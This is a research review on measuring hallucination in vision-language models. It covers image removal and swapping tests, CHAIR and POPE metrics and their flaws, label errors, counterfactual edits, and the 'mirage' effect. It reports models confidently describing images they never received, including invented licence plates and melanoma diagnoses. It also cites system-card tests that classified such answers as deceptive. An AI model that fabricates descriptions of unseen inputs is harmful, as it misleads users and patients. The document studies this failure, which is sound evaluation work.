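A reasonable objection to PDM is that running a model without its image takes it outside its training. Ideally, this run would give the average of the model's predictions over all the pictures that could go with the prompt, which is 0.5 each for "fridge" and "cupboard" in the example. But training on images and questions does not ensure this. Ahmed and colleagues state formally that the training loss does not depend on what the model does when the image is absent or is not one the question is about. If the model gave "fridge" 0.2 without an image, part of the PDM would reflect the unusual input rather than anything in the picture.

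The objection is weaker for models built on a pretrained language model, since text without an image is not new to them. A request to describe a missing image is still unusual, and models respond to it differently. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) found that one of their twelve models, Molmo-7B-D, returned an empty answer to every question without an image, so they gave it a plain grey picture instead. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports a test of LLaVA on 2,017 science questions that came with pictures. As the researchers removed more of the pictures, accuracy fell from 54.5 to 48.6 percent, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.31 to 0.38. A model that had properly allowed for the missing pictures would have become less confident, so LLaVA's probabilities without an image are a doubtful guide to what it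 would expect of a typical image.

Swapping avoids some of this because the model still receives an ordinary picture, but the choice of picture matters. G draws the replacement from images that go with the same question, so a question about a kitchen gets another kitchen. A random replacement might be a beach, and that pairing would be as unlike the training data as a question with no image. *Kaleidoscope* (2025) compares removal with random swaps on multiple-choice exam questions in many languages. Accuracy fell by a similar amount either way, about 3.4 percentage points without images. But the model was more likely to break the answer format with a random image, sometimes by stating that the picture did not match the question, whereas without an image it almost always just answered. Some of the loss from random swaps may therefore come from the model responding to the mismatch, which also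 shows dependence on the image, but in a different way than a wrong answer does.

Even a well-matched swap can hide an effect. Suppose the original image shows a kitchen with a fridge. The answer to "Is there a fridge?" should stay the same if the replacement kitchen also has a fridge, and change if it doesn't. *SHAPE* (2022) criticises the perceptual score for averaging over both kinds of swap, because they push the score in opposite directions and can cancel out, and proposes measuring them separately.

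A third method is to degrade the picture, which can have yet another effect. *Seeing without Looking* gave five models the option of answering "unknown". None of them ever chose it when there was no image. With heavy noise over the image, Gemma-12B chose it 78 percent of the time and Qwen3-32B 81 percent, while the other three hardly ever did. There is no neutral way to take an image away, so a claim that a model "does not use the image" should specify what the researchers put in its place. Removing the image is the right way to find out what the text alone predicts. Swapping it for a comparable one is a better way to test whether an answer depends on what the picture shows.

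### Whether learning to point reduces hallucination

Several papers in 2023 claimed that a model trained to locate objects would invent fewer of them. This seems plausible, since the model has to learn which words go with which parts of the picture. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) argued that the evidence was weak because it came mainly from yes-or-no questions about COCO photographs, which are also in the training data of most vision-language models.

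They trained models that differed only in whether the training included localisation. The basic training had 400,000 short COCO captions, 23,000 long ones and 170,000 yes-or-no questions. They added one or both of two tasks to this. The first, with 640,000 examples, was to give the bounding box for a description or describe the contents of a box. The second, with 150,000 examples, was to write captions with a box after each object. They repeated this with three language models. They then had the models caption 5,000 pictures from COCO and 5,386 from Objects365, a collection with labels for 365 types of object. The models had not trained on Objects365.

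The table shows the main results. The first column of figures gives the share of boxes that overlapped well enough with the correct one after training on both tasks. The other columns give the share of objects named in the models' captions that were not in the picture, without localisation training and after training on both tasks. This share is a version of the CHAIR score, which the next section explains.

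| Language model | Correct boxes | Invented objects, COCO | Invented objects, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 71.5% | 3.8% → 3.6% | 14.5% → 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 73.3% | 3.3% → 3.7% | 13.0% → 12.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 61.9% with the first task only, 73.7% with both | 3.7% → 3.6% | 12.4% → 12.6% |

The models learned to place boxes, and adding the second task made them better at it, but their captions had about as many invented objects as before. The largest improvement was two percentage points, for Llama-3 on Objects365. Results on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture, were inconsistent. With both tasks, Llama-3's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 79.9 percent on the hardest COCO questions but fell from 78.5 to 67.6 percent on questions about randomly chosen absent objects from the Objects365 categories that COCO lacks.

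Geigle and colleagues also had the trained models write a box for each object as they captioned. On Objects365, this reduced the share of invented objects by up to 2.4 points, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there. One model described a woman who was not in the image and gave a box for her. Another caption misidentified a rhinoceros as a second elephant, although the box was correctly placed around the animal.

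These examples suggest why the training had so little effect. These models treat the coordinates of a box as ordinary tokens and predict them from the text so far. Once "a woman" is in the caption, some set of numbers has to follow. The rhinoceros example shows a different problem. The model found the right region but gave it the wrong name, so the phrase was localised without being supported.

Geigle and colleagues conclude that there is "no causal link" between better localisation and less hallucination, which is too strong a conclusion for an experiment with small models and two tasks. They trained on less data and for fewer steps than many other developers, and they acknowledge that a benefit might appear at a larger scale. No direct follow-up seems to have tested this. The closest later work, *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (2026), studies when localisation helps models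 reason and finds that it helps most on tasks that are hard to describe in language. That would be compatible with a small effect on captions of everyday objects, since most of these have simple names.

### Right answers from wrong descriptions

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to misdescribe the picture. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) call a chain visually faithful if the image supports each step that describes it. They show that a model can misdescribe a picture and still answer correctly, or describe it correctly and then make a logical mistake.

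To measure this, they had Claude 4 Sonnet divide each chain into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. Claude then judged whether each perception step was correct. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of perception steps that are incorrect. For ThinkLite-VL, a model with seven billion parameters, the rate was 8.4 percent on the benchmark MMVP, 13.4 percent on MMEvalPro and 22.0 percent on HallusionBench.

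Uppaal and colleagues also used MMVP to test three other models, all trained from the same version of Qwen2.5-VL. Their results show that the two kinds of score can differ widely.

| Model | Unfaithful perception rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 50.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 30.7% |

Of the four models, the one with the most correct answers also had the highest share of wrong descriptions, and the one with the fewest correct answers had the lowest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but for these models, accuracy would have been a misleading estimate of hallucination.

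Uppaal and colleagues then tried to correct the chains by having a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flag wrong descriptions for the original model to rewrite. On MMVP, ThinkLite-VL's unfaithful rate fell from 8.4 to 1.7 percent and its accuracy rose from 35.0 to 39.7 percent. OpenVLThinker's unfaithful rate fell from 11.8 to 2.3 percent, but its accuracy also fell, from 50.7 to 47.7 percent. The sizes of these reductions are uncertain because the scoring model, Claude 4 Sonnet, came from the same family as the model that flagged the errors. Its counts of unfaithful steps had a correlation of 0.69 with those of two human annotators, both authors on the paper.

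A correct chain of reasoning may also have little to do with the answer, because the model could have got the answer from the wording of the question and written the chain to fit. Detecting this requires testing whether the answer depends on the picture. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a model reason about one picture, then replaced it with a similar one that had a different correct answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue. A model that used the new picture would have found the discrepancy. Across 800 pairs of pictures, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered correctly 34.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent when it saw only the second picture.

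Fourteen other open models also did worse after the swap. Models trained to reason at length were affected most. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 percentage points, while the ordinary version lost 17.9. But when the user asked it to look again in a new message, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking recovered to 85.4 percent. So the model could use the new picture, but whether it did depended on the surrounding text, and its own sentence about checking the image was not evidence that it had done so.

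*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) proposes a more direct check of models' self-reports. If a model attributes its answer to the text alone, the researchers remove the image and see whether the answer stays the same. If a model given only the text reports that it has all it needs, they restore the image and see whether the answer changes.

### Editing the evidence

A more precise test is to change only the detail that the model cites as the basis for its answer. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) automates this test. A vision-language model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer. A language model extracts the visual details cited in the explanation, and an image editor changes only one of them. The first model then answers and explains again, and a language model judges whether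 the new answer and explanation each fit the edit. The score is the share of edits for which both do.

On 120 questions about everyday pictures, the scores ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scoring rule required that changing any detail the explanation called decisive would change the output in a predictable way. This is too demanding when the picture contains other evidence for the same answer. For example, a model's explanation might list headlights, tyres and a windscreen as the evidence for a car. If an editor removes the headlights, the picture still shows a car, so the output should not have to change.

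The version of the test in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) allows for this. It accepts an unchanged answer if the rest of the picture still supports it and the new explanation does not cite the missing headlights. It also checks that each edit altered the intended region and left most of the rest alone. In one example, a model explains its answer by citing the strings of a racket. After the editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, the model gives the same answer and still cites the strings. This is a failure of both kinds, because the output has not followed the change and the strings are now a hallucination.

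The new benchmark has 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest, at 0.60, and Gemma 3 27B scored lowest, at 0.44. Answers generally fitted the edited pictures more often than explanations did. After a single edit, 71 percent of Gemini's answers fitted the new picture but only 61 percent of its explanations did, so it sometimes gave an acceptable answer while citing something that was no longer there.

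The scores of the two versions are not comparable because the rule, the pictures and the judge all changed. Changing the judge alone made a considerable difference in the 2025 test, where Gemini's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model that chose the edits and judged the results. But the scores do have some reliability. Two people who checked 100 of the edits in the 2026 test agreed on 88 of them, and the automatic judgement matched theirs in 83 of those 88. The researchers chose questions that were sensitive to edits, so the results do not show how often explanations fail in ordinary use. A pass does not prove that an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, and Ding and colleagues treat it only as a failure to find an inconsistency.

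Meivar and colleagues deal with redundant evidence by asking for an object's size in centimetres, which no single clue can settle. A photograph does not establish a microwave's size unless something gives the scale, so a model has to combine general information about microwaves with clues from the scene. On 331 questions about cluttered scenes, the best open vision-language models came within 10 percent of the true size 30.8 percent of the time. ChatGPT 5.5 reached 36.9 percent without the pictures, and a person with them reached 39.3 percent. A correct answer to such a question is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image.

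Meivar and colleagues greyed out everything in each picture except one object. For 8 of the 12 models, accuracy was clearly lower when the visible object was not the one in the question than when it was. The drop was largest for Qwen3-VL-235B, at 20.3 percentage points. These models' answers therefore depend on which object is visible. Making the object larger or smaller in the picture also changed the estimates, but not in a consistent direction, so the models responded to its apparent size without getting reliable information from it.

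## How invented objects are counted

To count invented objects, researchers need a rule for deciding which words name objects and whether those objects are in the picture. CHAIR, the measure Geigle and colleagues used, applies such a rule to captions. POPE uses yes-or-no questions about particular objects. The two measures differ enough that the same model can look fairly accurate on one and very inaccurate on the other.

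### CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) because the usual caption scores, which measure resemblance to human captions, did not reliably penalise invented objects. In their example of the woman on the phone, the caption with the invented bench scored 0.87 on one of these measures, CIDEr, while a correct caption without the bench scored 0.54.

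To compute CHAIR, a program first splits the caption into words and makes plurals singular. It then looks up each word in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 object categories, so that "player" counts as "person". It handles compounds separately so that "hot dog" doesn't count as "dog". *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) explains that the synonym list is needed because a model's "dog" would otherwise count as invented when the human captions mention only a "puppy".

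Finally, the program checks each object against a list of what is in the picture. This list combines COCO's object labels with the objects in the five human captions, because neither is complete. COCO has a category called "dining table" but no label for coffee tables or side tables, which people also call "tables", so a program using only the labels could count a correctly mentioned table as a hallucination. The same could happen with captions alone if a model correctly mentioned a toaster that all five people had left out. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone gave hallucination rates that were too high.

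CHAIR has two versions, one for objects and one for captions:

CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with an invented object / all captions

Suppose a photograph shows an oven, a sink and a toaster, and the caption is "A kitchen with an oven, a sink and a fridge". One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so CHAIRi is 1/3. CHAIRs is 1, because the only caption contains an invented object. Leaving out the toaster affects neither score, but it lowers a third measure, Cover, to 2/3. Cover is the share of the objects in the picture that the caption mentions. According to *VIGOR* (2026), the benchmark AMBER reports Cover alongside CHAIR.

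Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning models built on LSTMs, a type of neural network that predates transformers. Depending on the model, between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of captions had an invented object. CHAIR also captured information that the older measures had missed. Adding it to CIDEr raised the correlation with human ratings of captions for 500 pictures from 0.28 to 0.32.

CHAIR uses the narrow definition of hallucination and covers only 80 kinds of object, so an invented blender or window does not count. It also matches object names without checking what the sentence says about them, so it treats "there is no fridge" as a claim that there is one.

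### Why short captions score well

A model can lower its CHAIR score by writing less. The table shows three captions for the same kitchen. The last column is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of mentioned objects that are real and R is Cover.

| Caption | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Cover | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A kitchen with an oven, a sink and a fridge" | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| "A kitchen with an oven and a sink" | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
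| "A kitchen with an oven" | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.50 |

A model could move from the first caption to either of the others by stopping sooner, without recognizing what is in the kitchen any better. CHAIRs is especially sensitive to caption length. If each object a model mentions has an independent 10 percent chance of being invented, 27 percent of captions with three objects will contain an invented one, compared with 65 percent of captions with ten. CHAIRi would be 10 percent in both cases.

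Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced very different results. LLaVA averaged 64 words with a CHAIRi of 10.5 percent when asked for "a short caption", and 91 words with a CHAIRi of 18.8 percent when asked for "a brief description". Changing the prompt also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and another model, MultiModal-GPT.

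InstructBLIP had the lowest scores, with captions that averaged about eight words and a CHAIRi of 2.6 percent. But length does not fully explain the scores. MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest descriptions in response to the second prompt, at 116 words, but its CHAIRi was 9.2 percent, about half of LLaVA's. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no clear link between length and hallucination, though their captions averaged only nine words.

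*Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends reporting F1 with CHAIR to distinguish models that hallucinate less from those that merely describe less. *VIGOR* reports CHAIR at a short and a long output length. A CHAIR score is hard to interpret without at least one of these precautions.

### POPE and the habit of saying yes

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid both the effect of caption length and the need to extract objects from text. They chose 500 COCO pictures and wrote six questions about each, such as "Is there a fridge in the image?" Three questions are about objects listed in the picture's COCO labels, and three are about objects not listed there.

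POPE has three versions, which differ only in how the absent objects are chosen:

- **Random:** any COCO objects that are not in the picture.
- **Popular:** the objects that are most common in the whole collection but missing from this picture.
- **Adversarial:** the missing objects that most often appear together with the objects in this picture. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, give the example of asking about a refrigerator in a kitchen scene.

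InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7 percent on the random version to 81.4 percent on the popular one and 74.4 percent on the adversarial one. A later section discusses why likely objects are harder to reject.

Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model's share of "yes" answers shows whether it favors one answer. The next table gives the expected results on 100 questions for three hypothetical models that ignore the picture. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of objects in the picture that the model confirms.

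| Model | Absent objects it accepts | Accuracy | F1 | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 50 of 50 | 50% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 of 50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Always answers "no" | 0 of 50 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

None of the three models uses the image. But if we counted only the absent objects they say are present, the model that always answers "yes" would seem to hallucinate constantly, and the one that always answers "no" would seem never to. F1, POPE's main score, is also misleading, because it favours the model that always answers "yes".

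Some real models came close to the first row. On the adversarial questions, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" every time and LLaVA did so 99.1 percent of the time, which gave LLaVA an accuracy of 50.8 percent. A model that nearly always answers "yes" will have an F1 of about 66.7 percent however the question is worded, which weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for POPE. They took the test to be stable because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 percent across four wordings of the question.

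An apparent lean towards "yes" can also come from the scoring program. A model's vocabulary has separate tokens for "yes", "Yes" and the same words with a space in front. Jayakumar and Thilak put all 9,000 POPE questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, and it always answered with the capitalised tokens that begin with a space. They then scored the answers by comparing the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" without the space, tokens the model never produced. On the adversarial questions, this method counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes". This raised the share of "yes" from 45 to 76 percent and lowered F1 from 82.2 to 76.1 percent, although the model's answers were the same.

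Jayakumar and Thilak could not tell whether any published result used this method, because none of the six papers they surveyed states how the answers were read. The papers' adversarial F1 scores for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B ranged from 73.5 to 82.1 percent. Differences in numerical precision, prompts or decoding could also explain this range, so comparing POPE scores from different papers is risky.

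### Whether a wrong "yes" is the same failure

If a model answers "yes" when asked whether an absent fridge is in a picture, it has stated that the fridge is there. This report defines that as an object hallucination, just as if the model had mentioned the fridge in a caption. But the question supplies the word "fridge", and the model only has to choose between two answers. When it writes a caption, it chooses among all the words in its vocabulary and can leave out anything uncertain.

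A model can do much worse on yes-or-no questions about objects than in its own captions. LLaVA answered yes to about 98 percent of POPE's adversarial questions about absent objects, but at least 80 percent of the objects it named in its captions were in the images. It could not have written those captions without using the images, so most of its errors on POPE seem to come from a tendency to answer yes.

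Li and colleagues defend POPE by comparing the answers of two less biased models with their captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 and mentioned five. Nearly all the objects that the models mentioned also got a "yes". So a "no" is a good sign that the object will not appear in a caption. But the comparison does not show how often an object that wrongly gets a "yes" would appear in one, which someone would need to know to predict unprompted hallucinations from POPE. InstructBLIP's captions were so short that they would have left out most such objects anyway.

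*THRONE* (2024) separates hallucinations in free descriptions, which it calls Type I, from wrong answers to specific questions, which it calls Type II. Its tests of 11 models found limited progress on Type I, and it argues that POPE underestimates Type II. It seems best to use POPE to test how a model answers when someone else names the object, and captions to measure what the model invents unprompted.

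### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people check every object POPE asks about in its 500 pictures and agree on each answer. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3 percent were about objects that were not in the picture, and 13.8 percent were ambiguous. Of those whose official answer was "no", 1.7 percent were about objects that were in the picture, and 4.3 percent were ambiguous.

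Many of the wrong "yes" labels came from mistaking one object for a similar one, such as a scooter for a motorcycle or parsley for broccoli. The wrong "no" labels were mostly for objects that were hard to see, such as people behind glass. In the ambiguous cases, the answer depended on what the word meant, such as whether a teddy bear counted as a "bear".

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. The table shows the F1 scores of five of these models, averaged over the three versions of POPE.

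| Model | Original rank and F1 | Corrected rank and F1 | Original share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1st, 90.1% | 10th, 91.3% | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 3rd, 89.9% | 1st, 94.2% | 46.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 7th, 89.3% | 16th, 89.8% | 52.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12th, 88.7% | 2nd, 94.1% | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14th, 87.4% | 4th, 92.9% | 41.2% |

The models that answered "yes" more often fell in the ranking, probably because most of the label errors were in questions labeled "yes". Under the original labels, a model lost a point for correctly denying that the parsley was broccoli and gained one for agreeing that it was. The original ranking therefore rewarded some of the hallucinations it was meant to detect.

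These errors also limit how high an accurate model can score. By Neuhaus and Hein's figures, a model that answered every clear question correctly and matched half of the ambiguous labels by chance would have an accuracy of about 90 percent on the original POPE. Ovis2-8B already scored 90.5 percent. Above about 90 percent, a higher score may just mean the model reproduces more of COCO's mistakes.

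Most of the apparent errors by strong systems may not be errors. *SpecLook* (2026), which develops a method for choosing where in a picture to look, examined 234 answers that POPE had marked wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right and another 41 were answers to ambiguous questions, leaving 56 that still counted as wrong. Some newer work, including *Mask What Matters* (2026), uses the corrected labels for COCO pictures.

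### Beyond the 80 categories

Correcting COCO's labels does not add categories for the window or the blender. Newer measures use a language model to find objects of any kind in a caption. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) matches these objects to reference objects from human captions and an object detector, and scores them by how similar their meanings are. It found 13.6 percent more hallucinated objects than CHAIR in a set of COCO captions that people had checked for hallucinations, and 30.8 percent more on nocaps, a collection with many objects outside COCO's categories.

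OpenCHAIR has a language model judge whether each object in a caption is real, hallucinated or uncertain. *AdaIAT* (2026), which uses 2,000 OpenCHAIR images, gives the score as

hallucinated objects / (hallucinated objects + real objects).

Suppose a caption mentions an oven, a sink, a fridge and a blender, and the judge labels the oven and sink real, the fridge hallucinated and the blender uncertain. The blender is left out of the count, so the score is 1/3. If every unsupported object counted as a hallucination, the score would be 2/4. OpenCHAIR covers many more objects than CHAIR, but its scoring follows Liu and colleagues in not counting a claim as a hallucination when the evidence leaves it open.

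The pictures are another possible source of error. According to *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), an image generator made them to match captions that mention a wide variety of objects. If the generator left out an object, an accurate caption of the picture could disagree with the incorrect reference.

A collection of one model's mistakes goes out of date when developers replace the model. SHEEP, the dataset behind SHROOM-Visions, addresses this problem by including responses written by humans. Mickus and colleagues had ten vision-language models look for hallucinations in these responses and in those of each of the five models. The ten models' scores on the human-written responses correlated with their scores on the model-written ones at 0.71 to 0.92, so the human-written mistakes were a reasonable substitute. However, they can only test how well a system detects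 hallucinations, not how often a model produces them.

### What newer models score

POPE no longer separates good models well. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports results for nine recent open models, including Qwen3-VL, on 600 POPE questions each. Seven scored above 85 percent accuracy, and the top six had F1 scores within three points of each other. With 600 questions, chance alone can move an accuracy of 85 percent by about three points either way, so the order of the top six is unreliable.

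Researchers still use the older tests, often on older models. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) reports POPE and CHAIR scores for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023. Reusing the same tests and models makes it easier to compare a new method with earlier ones, but the scores provide little information about current models. Vo notes that no single measure has become standard.

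The differences reappear on harder questions. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a huge collection of web images for pictures in which models reported absent objects. It started with descriptions of misleading scenes, or with generated pictures that fooled a model but not an object detector, and then looked for similar real photographs. Some of the mistakes it found were easy to understand, such as reporting a dam in a picture of a waterfall, but others were stranger, such as reporting a leopard in pictures of beads.

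The benchmark DASH-B was built from pictures that had fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, after two people had checked that the objects were absent. Three other open models had correctly rejected an average of 96 percent of the absent objects on POPE, but they rejected only 49 percent on DASH-B. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rejected 77 percent on DASH-B. The results show that a model can score near the top of POPE and still accept many absent objects elsewhere. They do not measure how often models make such mistakes on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were chosen for misleading models.

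*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent commercial models. Its benchmark, UniHall, has 2,170 questions about whether an object is present, attributes, false premises, facts, and requests that a model should refuse. The table gives the share of responses that the automatic scoring counted as hallucinated.

| Model | Object presence | All questions |
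|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5 | 14.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 23.0% | 45.2% |

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models than those in the table. Every score for object presence is a multiple of half a percent, which suggests about 200 questions. With so few, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 is far too small to matter. The scoring agreed with human annotators about 74 percent of the time, and Zhou and colleagues report that it tends to penalise long answers. When they checked answers claim by claim, Gemini did not seem substantially more prone to fabrication than GPT. The table therefore does not show that Gemini 3 Pro identifies objects about as badly as a small LLaVA model.

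Zhou and colleagues then altered the questions and pictures automatically, for example by adding irrelevant text or distracting backgrounds, and kept the changes that caused the most hallucinations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall hallucination rate rose from 29.8 to 36.5 percent. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered that a picture had no car, but reported one after they changed the picture's style and added misleading text to the prompt.

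## Descriptions of images the model never received

CHAIR and POPE both check a model's words against a photograph. If the user forgets to attach the photograph, models often describe it anyway. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) named this the mirage effect. It defines a mirage as an answer that describes an image the model never received, without expressing doubt or acknowledging that the image is missing. The model has only text to work from, so a mirage is the extreme case of a description that comes from the language prior.

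### How often models describe a missing image

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions, to measure how often this happens. The questions fall into 20 categories of ten, including chest X-rays, licence plates, birds and paintings. Each question asks about an image that is not provided. The researchers sent the questions through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs) with no other instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to any question that could also be read as a general one, such as what phase the moon is in.

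GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average rates above 60 percent.

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and the number of people in a crowd as 98. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

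The mirage rate is a rough measure of hallucination because the judge looked only for hedges and admissions that the image was missing. It would not count "this is probably kidney tissue" as a mirage, although no image supports the claim, but it would count an irrelevant reply with no hedge or admission.

The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction of a kind common in evaluations, to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data". Most models then had mirage rates of 90 to 100 percent. Rates were lower in the developers' own chat apps than through the APIs, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" raised them again. Because that line is false, those results partly measure whether a model accepts a false statement in the prompt.

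### Developers' own tests

OpenAI ran a similar test for the system card, or report, that it published with GPT-5 in 2025. It removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and classified 87 percent of the responses from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9 percent for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with important content removed, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

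The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on chart questions without the charts. With strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", the rate rose from 34.3 percent for GPT-5.1 to 88.8 percent for GPT-5.2. With more lenient rules, it rose from 34.1 to 54 percent. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instructions when they conflicted with declining to answer. That can explain the gap between 54 and 88.8 percent, but not the rise under lenient rules.

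OpenAI's 9 percent rate for GPT-5 is far below the rate that Asadi and colleagues found. The two tests used different questions and judging instructions, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on the same situation it tested, so neither figure can be taken as GPT-5's general rate.

Results for later models are less direct. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) give no rate for missing images, but they show that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more context in health conversations when information might be missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8 percent on a test of "input hallucination" with missing context, compared with 80.8 percent for the best earlier Claude model. Higher scores are better, and the test is not specific to images.

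Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions about images to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without supplying the images. On questions about microscope images, the models answered 86 percent of the time on average and almost never declined. On questions about text in photographs, they answered 33 percent of the time and declined 49 percent. The other responses were empty. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79 percent of all the questions, so these results are weak evidence about that model. The difference between subjects is more informative, and a single mirage rate for all the questions would hide it.

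### Diagnoses without a scan

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart trace, a tissue slide and a photograph of a mole, without providing any of the images. They ran each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total. The diseases included heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers that would call for urgent action.

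If a photograph of a mole failed to upload, a patient could therefore receive a diagnosis of melanoma from a model that had seen no image. However, each prompt began with the false line about an attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", which makes the model more likely to name a disease. The experiment tested only Gemini, which might have pointed out the missing image more often without the false line.

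### Benchmark scores without the images

A model can also answer benchmark questions correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Across six benchmarks, each of four models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of its accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

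These scores include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. If a model answered 75 percent of them correctly with the scans and 50 percent without them by guessing at random, its mirage score would be 50/75, or 67 percent. So a score of 67 percent on those questions would be no evidence that the text contained clues to the answers.

The paper is also inconsistent about how much the images help. It states that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. But in a later experiment, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32.1 percent) correctly without images and 68.8 percent with them. The images therefore added 36.7 points, more than its accuracy without them, and the mirage score was 47 percent. The two experiments may have used different runs.

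There is stronger evidence that the text of some benchmarks reveals the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only, three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On unseen test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10 percent higher than radiologists on average. The model had no X-rays to use, so the wording of the questions and options must contain a great deal of information about the answers. The result does not show that radiologists are worse at reading X-rays, because they had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions.

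Researchers often look for questions with this flaw by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it was less accurate on all three of their benchmarks than when they left out the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. They infer that the model has two modes, one in which it behaves as if it had an image and draws on hidden patterns in the questions, and another in which it reasons more cautiously from the text.

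The result shows that asking a model to guess can lead researchers to underestimate how many questions it can answer without images. The idea that there are two modes is more speculative, because the extra instruction also told GPT-5.1 to write down its reason for the answer, which could have affected accuracy by itself, and the researchers tried this on only one model.

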